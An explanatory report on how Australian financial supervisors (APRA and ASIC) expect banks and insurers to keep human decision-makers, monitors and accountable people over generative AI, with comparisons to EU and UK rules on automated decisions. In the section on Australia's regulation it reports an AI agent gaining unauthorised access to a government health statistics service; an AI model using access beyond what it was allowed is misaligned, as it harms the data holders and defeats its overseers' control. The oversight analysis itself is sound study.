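# Supervisory expectations for meaningful human oversight of generative AI in banks and insurers

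## Supervisors, generative AI and the human roles at issue

Human oversight of AI in finance means that people in a bank or insurer direct, check and are accountable for what an AI system does. Financial supervisors in many countries ask for it, but they mean different things by it. One may want a loan officer to read every file, another may want an analyst to monitor the system and be able to switch it off, and a third may want an executive to risk losing pay if the system goes wrong. These differences matter more with generative AI, which produces text, code or other content in response to instructions, because it drafts documents and carries out tasks that used to require staff.

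### Prudential and conduct regulators

A prudential supervisor is a public authority that checks that banks and insurers are soundly run and can keep their promises to return deposits when customers need them and to pay legitimate claims. Australia's is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and most superannuation (pension) funds. APRA's *What is prudential regulation?* (2020) describes the work as preventive, on the reasoning that preventing a crisis costs less than cleaning up after one. Prudential regulators traditionally looked at financial measures such as capital, the cushion a firm holds against losses. More recently, they have also looked at poor leadership, bad pay practices and a lack of accountability. Oversight of AI belongs to this newer part of the job, because a bank can hold plenty of capital and still employ nobody who understands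 the model that screens its borrowers.

A conduct regulator, such as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), looks instead at how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The firms ASIC licenses must provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", must not mislead customers, and must have enough people and technology to provide those services properly.

The same fault can interest both regulators. If a bank's lending model wrongly turned down applicants from certain suburbs, ASIC would want to know whether the bank treated those people unfairly, while APRA would want to know why the bank's controls missed the fault and what else in the bank depends on the model. The law firm Mallesons makes a similar distinction in *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which says that AI in consumer services creates conduct risks and a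 weak AI strategy creates operational ones. The two regulators work closely together. They jointly administer the Financial Accountability Regime, which places duties on named executives, and in June and July 2026 they held roundtables on the most capable AI models. More than 380 people from banks, insurers, pension trustees and their service providers took part, according to another law firm, Thomsons.

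### Standards, guides, letters and speeches

Much of what supervisors have written about AI is not law. APRA's Prudential Handbook separates legally binding prudential and reporting standards from the guidance that supports them. Guidance usually takes the form of a practice guide, which sets out APRA's view of sound practice, though letters, FAQs and information papers also count. Practice guides may discuss legal requirements, but APRA's *Standards and practice guides* states that they create no enforceable requirements of their own. The handbook's list does not include speeches, which show firms where the regulator's attention is going but have little formal weight.

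In any of these documents, a supervisory expectation is what the supervisor says it will look for. It usually interprets a binding rule rather than being one.

Firms can't safely ignore a supervisor's letter. APRA calls itself a supervision-led regulator, meaning that it works mostly by pressing firms towards better practice, and it can send a team to review a firm. In an April letter on AI to every firm it regulates, APRA (2026) threatened stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. A letter may also matter legally, because some binding rules require protection to match the threat. Thomsons argues that a firm's knowledge therefore counts, so a firm that both regulators have warned about AI-driven cyber attacks can't later call the threat unforeseeable. The argument concerns cyber risk but seems likely to carry over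 to other rules that require firms to do what is adequate or reasonable, though how far would depend on the rule.

Three binding standards do most of the work for AI:

- **CPS 220, Risk Management:** a bank or insurer must maintain a risk management framework that covers all its material risks.
- **CPS 230, Operational Risk Management:** a firm must identify its critical operations, decide how much disruption to them it can tolerate, and manage the suppliers it relies on.
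- **CPS 234, Information Security:** a firm's ability to protect its information must keep up with the threats to it.

All three are technology-neutral, so they apply to a language model as they would to any other system and leave the firm to work out what that requires. Thomsons criticised this style of regulation because it "simply declines to describe the bar". This leaves a wide gap on human oversight, since a duty to manage all material risks does not settle whether a person must read a credit assessment before the bank acts on it.

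### Australia's decision not to legislate guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, with requirements on testing, transparency and accountability, and ASIC publicly supported them. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December 2025, instead kept existing, largely technology-neutral law as the foundation and left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, by the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), calls this a major reversal and treats it as confirmation that the mandatory guardrails will not come. The government's decision meant that APRA and ASIC had to say what oversight AI needs in banks and insurers, using the rules they already had.

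The government has since moved back towards legislation, though mostly not on how banks and insurers use AI. In July 2026 it announced a national AI standard, with a bill expected in early 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a likely focus on large data centres and artists' rights, plus some guidance on responsible use that is not yet settled. On 10 November 2026, after an agent built by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service, the prime minister announced binding duties for developers of the most advanced models and a new AI safety regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, lists the proposed duties as security controls, independent evaluation of models, published safety frameworks and prompt reporting of incidents.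 These would apply to the companies that build the models, so a bank that uses another company's model to draft credit assessments would still take its obligations from the prudential standards and its licence.

One new rule applies directly to the bank. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires an organisation to describe in its privacy policy any decisions with a significant effect on people that a computer program makes or substantially supports. Thomsons notes that credit and insurance claims are obvious examples. The rule does not require a person to make these decisions.

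### How generative AI differs from a scoring model

Banks used statistical models for decades before generative AI. A typical credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and repayment history, gives each a weight, and returns a number for the chance of default. The same facts always produce the same number. Analysts can test the model against old loans with known outcomes, and in simpler models they can see which facts raised or lowered the score.

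Generative AI usually relies on a large language model, which learns patterns from vast amounts of text and builds its answer piece by piece. This changes the work of checking the answer in several ways.

A bank can check a model's scores by comparing them with outcomes, but generative AI produces open-ended text that someone has to read. For example, a three-page credit assessment may be correct except for one sentence that counts a single month's overtime as regular income, and a reviewer would have to compare the assessment with the payslips to find it. Fluent writing makes the error harder to notice because the wrong sentence reads as well as the others.

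The same request can also produce a different answer on another day, and a supplier can change the underlying model. APRA found that firms still relied on checks made at one point in time or on a sample of cases, which it considered badly suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". It also criticised a tendency to treat AI as just another technology.

It is hard to trace why a language model gave a particular answer. If asked, the model will generate an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. A credit officer who finds the explanation convincing may therefore still not know the reasons for the answer.

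Banks generally get large models from technology companies, often as part of other software. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses, and it found few tested plans for replacing that provider. Firms often could not see the training data or who the supplier's subcontractors were. APRA also saw little evidence of contract terms that gave firms a right to audit or dealt with changes to the model.

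These are differences of degree, and older models can be just as opaque. ASIC describes a lender that predicted default using an ordinary credit-scoring model, not a language model, from an outside platform. About ten months after the launch, an internal report called the model a "black box" and said that staff had built it with limited understanding of the platform. The lender kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler one. ASIC also cautions that a complex model is not inherently riskier than a simple one, because much depends on what the firm does with it.

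An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can act in other systems, for example by making a payment. An agent may therefore have sent money by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a drafting tool's mistake has no effect until someone uses the draft.

### What banks and insurers use it for

The most recent regulatory evidence comes from APRA, which examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. All were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in software engineering, claims triage, loan processing, fraud and scam disruption, and customer interaction. Firms were moving from internal productivity tools to customer-facing applications. APRA published no percentages, and because it chose large firms, its findings are weak evidence of AI adoption at small mutual banks.

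For actual counts, one has to go back to ASIC's *Beware the gap* (REP 798, 2024). ASIC collected 624 uses of AI, as of December 2023, from 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. It defined AI broadly to include advanced data analytics as well as generative systems. It counted only uses that affected consumers directly or indirectly, and excluded back-office functions and trading.

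Generative AI then made up 5% of the uses in operation (22 systems) and 22% of those in development (26 systems). All but four of the 48 dated from 2023 or had yet to launch. Firms mostly used them to write first drafts, summarise calls and look up internal policies. They tightly limited the use of generative AI with customers, for example to chatbot answers that staff had vetted beforehand. Across all types of AI, outside companies had developed the models in 30% of uses, and in all uses at four licensees.

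The licensees' plans for AI were ahead of their governance of it. Fourteen of the 23 planned to expand their use of AI within a year, but only about half had updated their risk policies or procedures for it. Twelve had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a similar concept, and ten had a policy on telling customers about AI. None appeared to have specific arrangements for customers to contest an outcome that AI had influenced.

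ASIC chose the licensees it thought most likely to be using AI, so these figures probably overstated adoption across the industry at the time. Three years later, they almost certainly understate current adoption. ASIC also examined paperwork and practices but did not test what happened to customers, so its report can show that a safeguard was missing but not how much harm followed.

In its corporate plan for 2026–27, ASIC (2026) commits to another review of AI use, covering banks' customer-facing services. iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* adds that the review will focus on emerging uses. Martin (2026), in *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities*, reported in late November that AI-driven harm to consumers is also among ASIC's enforcement priorities for 2027.

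### Three human roles

In its 2024 review, ASIC asked licensees whether their models operated with a "human in the loop", and most said that most of their models did. But the phrase covered very different arrangements. In some firms, a person made the decision, using the model's output as one input. In others, a person saw only the exceptions the system referred to them. In others still, people had helped to train the model or tested it from time to time.

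This section distinguishes three human roles. The *decision-maker* makes each decision. The *monitor* watches the system and can intervene. The *accountable person* answers for the results, whether or not they saw the case.

Strictly, a human "in the loop" is the decision-maker, who must act before anything happens to the customer. A human "on the loop" is the monitor, who lets the system run and steps in if something looks wrong. The accountable person is neither in nor on the loop, although firms and regulators sometimes use "human in the loop" for that role too.

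The arrangements ASIC found look less alike when sorted by these roles. A firm that refers exceptions to a person has a decision-maker for those cases but not for the rest. A firm that tests its model every quarter has a monitor, but a slow one. People who helped train a model may finish their work before it is used with customers, so that work alone gives them none of the three roles.

One person can hold two roles, and in a small insurer the head of claims might hold all three. But the roles don't substitute for one another. A firm can name a responsible executive and still have nobody who reads the files, and someone who reads them diligently may have no power over how the firm has set up the system.

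Financial firms already divide such work among three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes a risk, such as the lending department, and it manages that risk day to day. The second is a separate risk function that checks the business, and the third is internal audit, which examines both. Decision-makers and most monitors normally sit in the first line, and the second line should check whether the monitors are looking at the right things. This arrangement depends on risk and audit staff understanding what they are checking. APRA found that many risk and audit functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where systems acted as agents or took decisions automatically.

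### Three examples

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank's fraud model scores the payment and blocks it if the score passes a set limit. This takes milliseconds, so no person can make the decision. The model is usually of the older, predictive kind, but the example shows where speed rules out a human decision. People set the limit beforehand, and afterwards they monitor how many honest customers the system blocks and take calls from customers whose payments were blocked. ASIC found a similar arrangement in which a suspicious transaction went to a person for review, and still classed it as automated.

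In a loan application, a language model might read the applicant's payslips and bank statements and draft a credit assessment that recommends approving or declining the loan. A credit officer then reads the draft and decides. ASIC would call this a non-automated decision, its term for cases where a person makes the final check. The officer is formally the decision-maker, but whether that is true in practice depends on factors such as how long the officer has for each file, whether the original documents are available, and what happens to officers who disagree with the draft too often. A wrong decision could deny a family a house or leave it with a debt it can't repay.

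Suppose a policyholder reports storm damage to an insurer that uses an AI agent. The agent compares the claim form and photographs with the policy, then sorts the claim as simple, complex or suspicious. It pays simple claims below a fixed sum and sends all others to a claims assessor. The fixed sum is an escalation threshold, a limit set in advance at which an AI system must stop and pass the matter to a person. The assessor is a human decision-maker for the referred claims, while the claims the agent pays have only a human monitor, who looks at totals and samples after payment. This goes further than the key uses ASIC recorded in its 2023 sample, where insurers automated one component of the claims decision and people stayed responsible for the decision as a whole. One overpaid claim hardly matters to an insurer, but the same misreading of a policy clause, repeated across every claim from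 a large storm before anyone checks a sample, could matter a good deal. So could repeatedly marking honest claims as suspicious.

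## What APRA expects and how its position has moved

In 2024 APRA insisted on only one of the three human roles, the accountable person. Since April 2026 it has also expected "human involvement" for high-risk decisions, though it has not defined the phrase. It made this change without writing a new rule, so readers must piece together its position from speeches, a letter and a joint paper with ASIC. Most of these deal mainly with other subjects, such as cyber attacks, and contain a sentence or two on human oversight.

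### The 2024 speech

APRA's early advice on AI was to be cautious. In August 2023 Therese McCarthy Hockey, one of the members who run the regulator, told firms to investigate AI tools before using them, monitor them afterwards and make sure the board was overseeing the work. In *Taking flight* (2024), a speech to a finance industry conference on 22 May 2024, McCarthy Hockey said APRA now supported experiments with AI at firms that had robust technology and a good record of managing risk. Other firms should be cautious, and any firm unsure which group it was in could ask APRA for an assessment.

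APRA had no plans for new rules because the government was already working on guardrails for the whole economy and, more importantly, because APRA thought its existing framework was adequate "for the time being". McCarthy Hockey cited CPS 234 for cyber attacks, CPS 230 for risks from suppliers, and a practice guide, CPG 235, for data protection. This defence was weaker than it may have sounded, because CPS 230 had not yet taken effect, a practice guide creates no enforceable duties, and none of the risks she listed concerned who should make a decision. The first reason lapsed in December 2025, when the government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails, but APRA has not changed its mind about new rules.

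McCarthy Hockey did warn in the speech that she expected the downsides of generative AI to grow, especially if firms let it operate "more independently of human oversight and control". As models become more complex and opaque, people find it harder to notice that an analysis has gone wrong and to work out why. A bank that relied on faulty analysis could misjudge its credit risk or the capital it needs, which prudential supervision is meant to prevent.

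APRA's main concern was governance, and most of its advice was for boards. It said directors should ask whether they know enough to challenge management on AI, and what training or outside help they need. They should check that staff in all three lines of defence understand their roles, and that managers can tell when employees use AI without permission. They should also examine the firm's data, because even an excellent model produces poor results from poor data, and APRA thought many institutions needed to improve theirs considerably.

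In the last piece of advice, on accountability, McCarthy Hockey compared AI to outsourcing, where a firm can hand over the work but not the full responsibility for it. Every firm therefore needs a "human in the loop", meaning "an actual person who is accountable for ensuring it operates as intended". That person need not take part in the AI's decisions, such as when a bank has to quickly stop a payment that looks fraudulent. APRA wanted someone to answer for the algorithm, its sound operation and its results.

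APRA uses the phrase in an unusual way, since it strictly means a decision-maker. An insurer's head of claims could meet APRA's definition without reviewing any claims, although they would be wise to appoint someone to monitor the system.

The fraud example is a good argument for leaving people out of fast decisions, but not slow ones. A home loan application takes days, so a bank that lets a model decide it can't justify that by a lack of time. McCarthy Hockey gave no example of a slow decision. The speech ended with the line that AI can be a valuable co-pilot but "should never be your autopilot", which suits a stricter standard, since a model that blocks card payments by itself is an autopilot in any ordinary sense. The closing line of a speech is weak evidence of APRA's position, but a bank that took it literally would involve people in decisions where the definition doesn't require them.

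The definition also suited what firms were doing at the time. Apart from fraud detection, the examples in the speech were mostly tools that helped staff: software that checked long documents against a policy, bots that simulated customers for product testing, prompts for call-centre workers, and programs that wrote code. If a person still makes every decision about customers, expecting someone to be accountable for the tool is not obviously a low standard.

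APRA was itself trying out AI, and its own arrangements were closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. One tool sorted the written comments in surveys of firms' risk culture and marked them as positive or negative, so that specialists knew where to look. Another, still in testing, compared a firm's description of an incident with the firm's severity rating and listed apparent mismatches. APRA's staff made the judgements in both cases, but the model influenced which comments and incidents they read closely, so an incident it wrongly passed over might get less attention. An insurer that refers only some claims to an assessor has the same problem.

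### "Meaningful" oversight in October 2025

Another APRA member, Suzanne Smith, took the next step in a speech to auditors in Sydney on 28 October 2025. In *A time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks*, Smith (2025) observed that generative AI "removes traditional human guardrails from decision-making processes". APRA was encouraging firms to respond with strong ethical frameworks and accountability mechanisms, so that human oversight "remains meaningful" as systems become more autonomous.

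The speech did not explain what makes oversight meaningful, and "encouraging" is a mild word for a regulator to use. Still, "meaningful" adds to the 2024 definition, because a firm can have an accountable person without having meaningful oversight. The worry about lost guardrails likewise concerns the people who used to stand between a piece of analysis and a decision, and an executive who answers for the system does not replace them.

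Law firms often describe APRA as requiring "meaningful oversight" of AI. APRA used the word "meaningful" in this speech, but its letter to regulated firms six months later refers to "appropriate oversight" and never uses "meaningful". Lawyers who combine the two may well be describing what APRA wants, but the combination is their own interpretation.

Smith acknowledged that many auditors were still working out how far they had to go before giving an opinion on an AI system, and whether they needed to "check the math". Smith thought the answers were still evolving and pointed to international frameworks as a starting point. In the meantime, auditors could assess how their firm monitors and oversees its AI systems' output. Smith repeated that existing standards were sufficient and announced that APRA would examine a group of larger institutions before the end of the year.

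### The review of eleven firms

APRA reported the results of that review, which covered eleven firms, in its letter of 30 April 2026. McCarthy Hockey later called the firms representative, although the letter describes them as a sample of the largest. APRA used words such as "many", "some" and "few" to indicate how common its findings were, and in a sample of eleven, "few" might mean two firms.

The letter has a part for boards and an attachment with more detailed findings for the executives in charge of risk, technology and information security.

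Boards were keen on AI, mainly for productivity and customer service, but many directors were still acquiring the technical knowledge to question it. APRA found that they relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look hard enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. This matters for oversight lower down, because directors who have heard about a claims system only from its vendor are poorly placed to ask whether the insurer has enough people checking the claims.

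APRA now expects boards, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to set the firm's direction and provide effective challenge, which means critical questioning by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to bring about change. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring, reporting and clearly defined triggers for action when a system is not working as it should. These triggers are like escalation thresholds but can apply to a whole system. For example, an insurer might decide in advance to stop its claims agent if more than 2% of the payments in a weekly sample are wrong.

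In the attachment, APRA reported that most firms accepted that existing standards cover AI, but that few had turned this into working arrangements. Controls were weak after launch, when firms should have been watching how models behaved, managing changes to them and retiring old ones. APRA's minimum expectations for governance are:

- policies and reporting lines that promote safe and responsible adoption of AI
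- ownership and accountability at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning
- an inventory of AI tools and their uses
- "human involvement for high-risk decisions and accountability"
- staff training on the use, misuse and limits of AI.

The inventory matters because a firm cannot oversee a tool it does not know it has. APRA found staff using AI tools outside the approved controls. Firms often relied on a written policy, or on detecting the use afterwards, when they could have used technical controls to block it.

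Other expectations in the attachment also affect what a human overseer can do. Where AI supports a critical operation, APRA expects a credible fallback. A bank that cannot process loans any other way will be reluctant to switch the system off, even if a monitor has the power to do so. APRA also expects firms to have controls over agents and other autonomous workflows, and noted that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems to non-human users. Those systems determine which accounts an agent can open and which payments it can make.

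The expectations about suppliers serve a similar purpose. Contracts and governance arrangements should let a firm understand how a supplier's model behaves, how well it performs and when it changes materially. For example, a credit officer may have learned over six months that a drafting tool tends to overlook overtime. If the supplier replaces the model, that knowledge may immediately be out of date, and the officer can't allow for the change without being told about it.

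APRA expects continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is, how explainable the model's results are and how it might affect customers. Few firms had continuous validation or monitoring in place. It also expects risk functions and internal audit to have the skills and tools to assess AI independently, including AI agents. These passages focus much more on monitoring systems than on deciding individual cases. That fits APRA's media release on the letter, in which McCarthy Hockey asked firms to narrow the gap between the power of their technology and "their ability to monitor and control it".

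### What "human involvement" adds, and what it leaves open

APRA expects a person to be involved when a decision carries high risk, and this is the expectation that changes its position. The awkward wording could call for human involvement in high-risk decisions and, separately, for accountability, or it could call for human involvement in both the decisions and the accountability for them. The difference matters little, because both readings include human involvement in the decisions and another item on the same list already covers accountability.

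That goes beyond the 2024 definition, and the change looks deliberate. In 2024 McCarthy Hockey said that a human in the loop "doesn't necessarily mean human involvement in AI decisions". She also signed the 2026 letter, which makes "human involvement" a minimum expectation for one class of decisions.

This is weak evidence of a major shift in policy. The letter does not mention the earlier definition or announce a change to it, and a line between the inventory and staff training is an odd place to make such a shift. The two texts are also compatible, since "not necessarily" leaves room for some decisions that do need a person. The most plausible reading is that every AI system needs an accountable person and that high-risk decisions also need some further human involvement. It is much less clear whether that involvement has to include making the decision, because "involvement" is a broad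 term.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft its credit assessments and counts home loans as high-risk. It could have an officer read every file and decide. It could let the model approve loans and send only the proposed refusals to an officer. Or it could let the model decide everything while an analyst examines fifty loans a week and can stop the system. All three involve a human, but in the third the human only monitors the system and doesn't decide any applications. The letter does not rule out the third option, although it stretches the phrase, as people don't usually speak of being involved in a decision they never saw.

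APRA also does not define "high-risk" or indicate whose risk counts. As a prudential supervisor, it might be expected to mean risk to the firm. One bad home loan does not threaten a large bank, so on that view individual lending would mostly fall outside the term, and human involvement would apply to decisions such as where to set the approval cut-off or whether to make a very large corporate loan. If harm to customers counts too, then refusing a family a mortgage or denying a claim after a house fire is plainly high-risk. The letter gives some support to this wider view, because it tells firms to consider effects on customers when they monitor AI and criticises them for overlooking bias and privacy.

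The two views differ less when a system repeats the same mistake. Martin (2026), in *APRA flags household debt risk as housing market weakens*, reports that national home prices had fallen by about 6% between March and November 2026, that household debt stood at around 180% of disposable income, and that APRA was watching for signs that competition was eroding lending standards. The report is not about AI, but a drafting tool that regularly overstated applicants' incomes would loosen a bank's lending standards without anyone deciding to, and no single file would look alarming. Officers who read one file at a time could miss the pattern, while a monitor who compared drafts with payslips across a few hundred loans would be more likely to find it. A bank that put a person on every file and then stopped monitoring would have met the letter's wording on high-risk decisions but would still have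 a prudential problem.

It is also unclear what counts as a decision. An insurer's AI agent that marks a storm claim as suspicious has not refused it, but the policyholder may wait weeks for money while an assessor investigates. The insurer could call the mark a step in the process and the assessor's ruling the decision. The policyholder might consider the mark itself a decision, because it delays money needed for repairs.

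In the fraud example, blocking the purchase of a coffee is low-risk, and the 2024 definition deals with it well enough. But a customer could lose a house if the bank blocks the transfer of the deposit on the day of settlement, and the bank still has to stop a suspicious transfer before the money leaves. If such a block is high-risk, a person can be involved only beforehand, by setting the limits, or immediately afterwards, in a quick review. APRA has not said whether either would be enough. The quick review seems better because the reviewer looks at the affected customer's case.

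Finally, the letter does not describe the person who must be involved, or require that they have the time, information or authority to overrule the model. A bank could give a junior employee three hundred files a day and an "approve" button, and claim that a human was involved in each one. APRA's supervisors would presumably find this inadequate, and Smith's remark about meaningful oversight is good evidence of that, but they would have to rely on something other than the wording of this expectation.

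### From May to November 2026

In its later statements, APRA has treated AI as more urgent but has not defined any of these terms. In its May half-yearly review of financial system risks, APRA (2026) quoted its chair, John Lonsdale, as saying that AI developments were "outpacing the ability of many entities to manage the risks".

McCarthy Hockey returned in June to the conference where the 2024 definition had first appeared. *'Fight fire with fire'* (Suljanovic, 2026) reported the speech on 24 June. According to the text APRA published, firms had mostly been experimenting with AI a year or two earlier, and were now using it in ways that were "decision-critical, customer-facing and operationally embedded". This helps to explain why an accountable person might no longer be enough, although McCarthy Hockey did not draw that conclusion. The speech was mainly about cyber attacks, dependence on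 suppliers and quantum computing, and added nothing on human involvement in decisions about customers.

APRA did add a point about losing access to a system. The American company Anthropic had just extended access to its most advanced model to selected organisations outside the United States, including some in Australia, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign access. APRA concluded that firms should know who controls access to a model they depend on, and what they would do if that access were withdrawn. If a bank's credit officers have spent two years checking AI drafts, too few of them may still be able to write an assessment from scratch.

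APRA wanted firms to keep exploring AI. McCarthy Hockey said that failing to do so could be an existential risk for a firm, and that security teams would have to fix weaknesses at "machine speed", which requires automation. APRA wants less waiting for people in that kind of work. That would be hard to achieve if a person had to approve every action, so people have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide what the defensive system may do by itself.

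On 27 August, APRA (2026) announced a paper on APRA and ASIC's nine roundtables, which more than 600 people attended by the regulators' count. The paper, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (APRA and ASIC, 2026), reports that participants wanted boards to settle matters such as escalation and authority before a crisis, because there may be no time to refer them upwards once one starts. Its questions for boards include whether the firm has already decided when to shut systems down, and whether it has tested those decisions under pressure. If directors would be debating them for the first time during an incident, the firm should treat that as a priority gap.

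The paper is about cyber incidents, but its advice would also suit an insurer's AI claims agent. If the agent starts overpaying storm claims at 2 am on a Sunday, staff need to know who may stop it and on what evidence. APRA and ASIC accept that AI used for cyber defence also needs accountability, monitoring and human oversight. The paper's standing is a little uncertain because it opens under a heading about the regulators' expectations but mostly summarises what participants said. Its questions for boards are ones participants thought useful. A firm would be wise to prepare answers, but calling the questions requirements would go too far.

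APRA turned the concern into supervisory work in its corporate plan for 2026–27, released on 20 August. Cueto (2026), in *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*, reports that the plan includes reviews of AI governance and of CPS 230, and a commitment to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat. That commitment makes a detailed new standard on human oversight less likely in the near term, although APRA could make room for one by cutting other requirements.

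By November APRA's tone was sharper. Wood (2026) reported in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* that Lonsdale said "to be blunt" two of APRA's three concerns about AI had escalated. If governance was still lagging more than six months after the letter, the letter had not yet produced the improvement APRA wanted. Recamara (2026) adds in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* that APRA's 2027 stress test will model AI-driven disruption for the first time, and that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. Such a test could show whether firms can keep working when a system fails, but it would be less suited to showing whether the people who check credit assessments ever change one.

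### How APRA could enforce its expectations

The April letter is not a rule, so a bank can't breach it. To take formal action, APRA would normally have to show that the bank had failed to meet a binding standard. Consistent with this, APRA threatens action in the letter against firms that fail to "identify, manage or control AI risks" in proportion to their size, scale and complexity, not merely because no human took part in a decision.

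Suppose an insurer's AI agent misreads a flood clause for six weeks and wrongly rejects several hundred claims while nobody is monitoring it. APRA could argue that the insurer had failed to manage a material risk, as CPS 220 requires. If the insurer had identified claims handling as a critical operation, APRA could also argue that it had fallen short of CPS 230. If the agent had exposed customers' records, APRA could rely on CPS 234 as well. The lack of a human check would not itself be a breach, but it would be evidence that the insurer had managed the risk badly.

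This gives firms a possible defence. An insurer might have no assessor on small claims but test the agent every day and record a very low error rate. It could argue that this controls the risk better than tired assessors would. APRA could reply that the letter it sent the insurer named human involvement as a minimum for high-risk decisions, but the insurer could answer that small claims were never high-risk. The dispute would then depend on the meaning of "high-risk", which APRA has not defined, and that would weaken its position if it wanted to make an example of the insurer. APRA would have a stronger case against a firm with neither assessors nor test results.

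APRA is likely to start by putting pressure on firms. In its April letter, it describes plans to review individual firms, work on themes across the industry, and engage with AI suppliers, and it urges firms to raise unexpected or heightened AI risks with their supervisors early. About six years after CPS 234 took effect, Smith reported that a programme of assessments had found deficiencies across the sector, including weak authentication controls and irregular testing, and that APRA was working with firms to close the gaps. If APRA responded that way to shortcomings under a binding and fairly specific standard, firms that fall short on an undefined phrase in a letter can probably expect discussions before any court action.

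Neither the June speech nor the August paper mentions any enforcement action over a firm's use of AI, and the reports of APRA's November statements mention none by APRA. APRA may still have taken some, since supervisors do much of their work in private, but firms have no published case showing how much human involvement is enough. In its April media release, APRA ruled out additional requirements only "at this stage", and in the letter it committed to considering whether it needs further policy action.

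## When human involvement counts as meaningful

APRA has not defined the human involvement it expects. Data protection lawmakers and regulators had to, because some of their strictest rules apply only when no person takes a real part in a decision. If any human involvement were enough, a bank could avoid those rules by paying someone to click "approve". The data protection definitions are much more precise than anything APRA has published, though they don't bind APRA and come from law meant to protect individual customers rather than the soundness of firms.

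### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a ban, so a firm can breach it even if no customer complains. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the European Commission later tried to change that reading, but it is still the law.

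The ban has three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if a contract with the customer makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

The rule's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "solely", which the EU's data protection authorities interpreted in guidelines first adopted in 2017. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a technology body for London's councils, quotes their view that human intervention takes a decision outside the rule only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted another passage, which says that if a customer asks for a review after the decision,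 the reviewer must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must assess the case thoroughly.

The Court of Justice had to decide what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked what information it held, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions. On that view, OQ would get no explanation from either company, since SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender had not calculated the score.

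On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that the score could be the automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's chance of repaying. The calculation was automatic, and it affected the applicant significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let firms get around Article 22.

The ruling depended on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that this finding made the score count as a decision. A score that lenders often disregarded might not have qualified. The Court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score, so the judgment gives banks no safe threshold.

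It is unclear how far the ruling extends to a drafting tool inside a single bank. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that the applicant could have ended up with an explanation from none of them. A bank that runs its own tool doesn't create that gap, but the worry about circumvention applies just as well. A court that shared this worry would probably want to know the override rate, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers change or reject. If officers accept 99% of the drafts, the rate alone can't show whether the drafts are very good or the officers aren't reading them.

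The broad reading of "decision" is also relevant to the insurer's agent that marks a storm claim as suspicious. If assessors nearly always delay or reject the claims it marks, the insurer would struggle to argue in a European court that the mark was only a step in the process.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly because it had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cost them income. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so the courts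 may take a different view. The outcome could matter to banks that automatically freeze accounts on suspicion of fraud.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The chapter *Rights of the data subject* now sets out the test in law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their ability to repay.

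A lack of meaningful human involvement has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A British bank may generally refuse a loan automatically, provided it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A life insurer that uses medical records can fully automate a significant decision only with the applicant's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Whether that insurer's decision is lawful may therefore depend on the quality of the underwriter's involvement.

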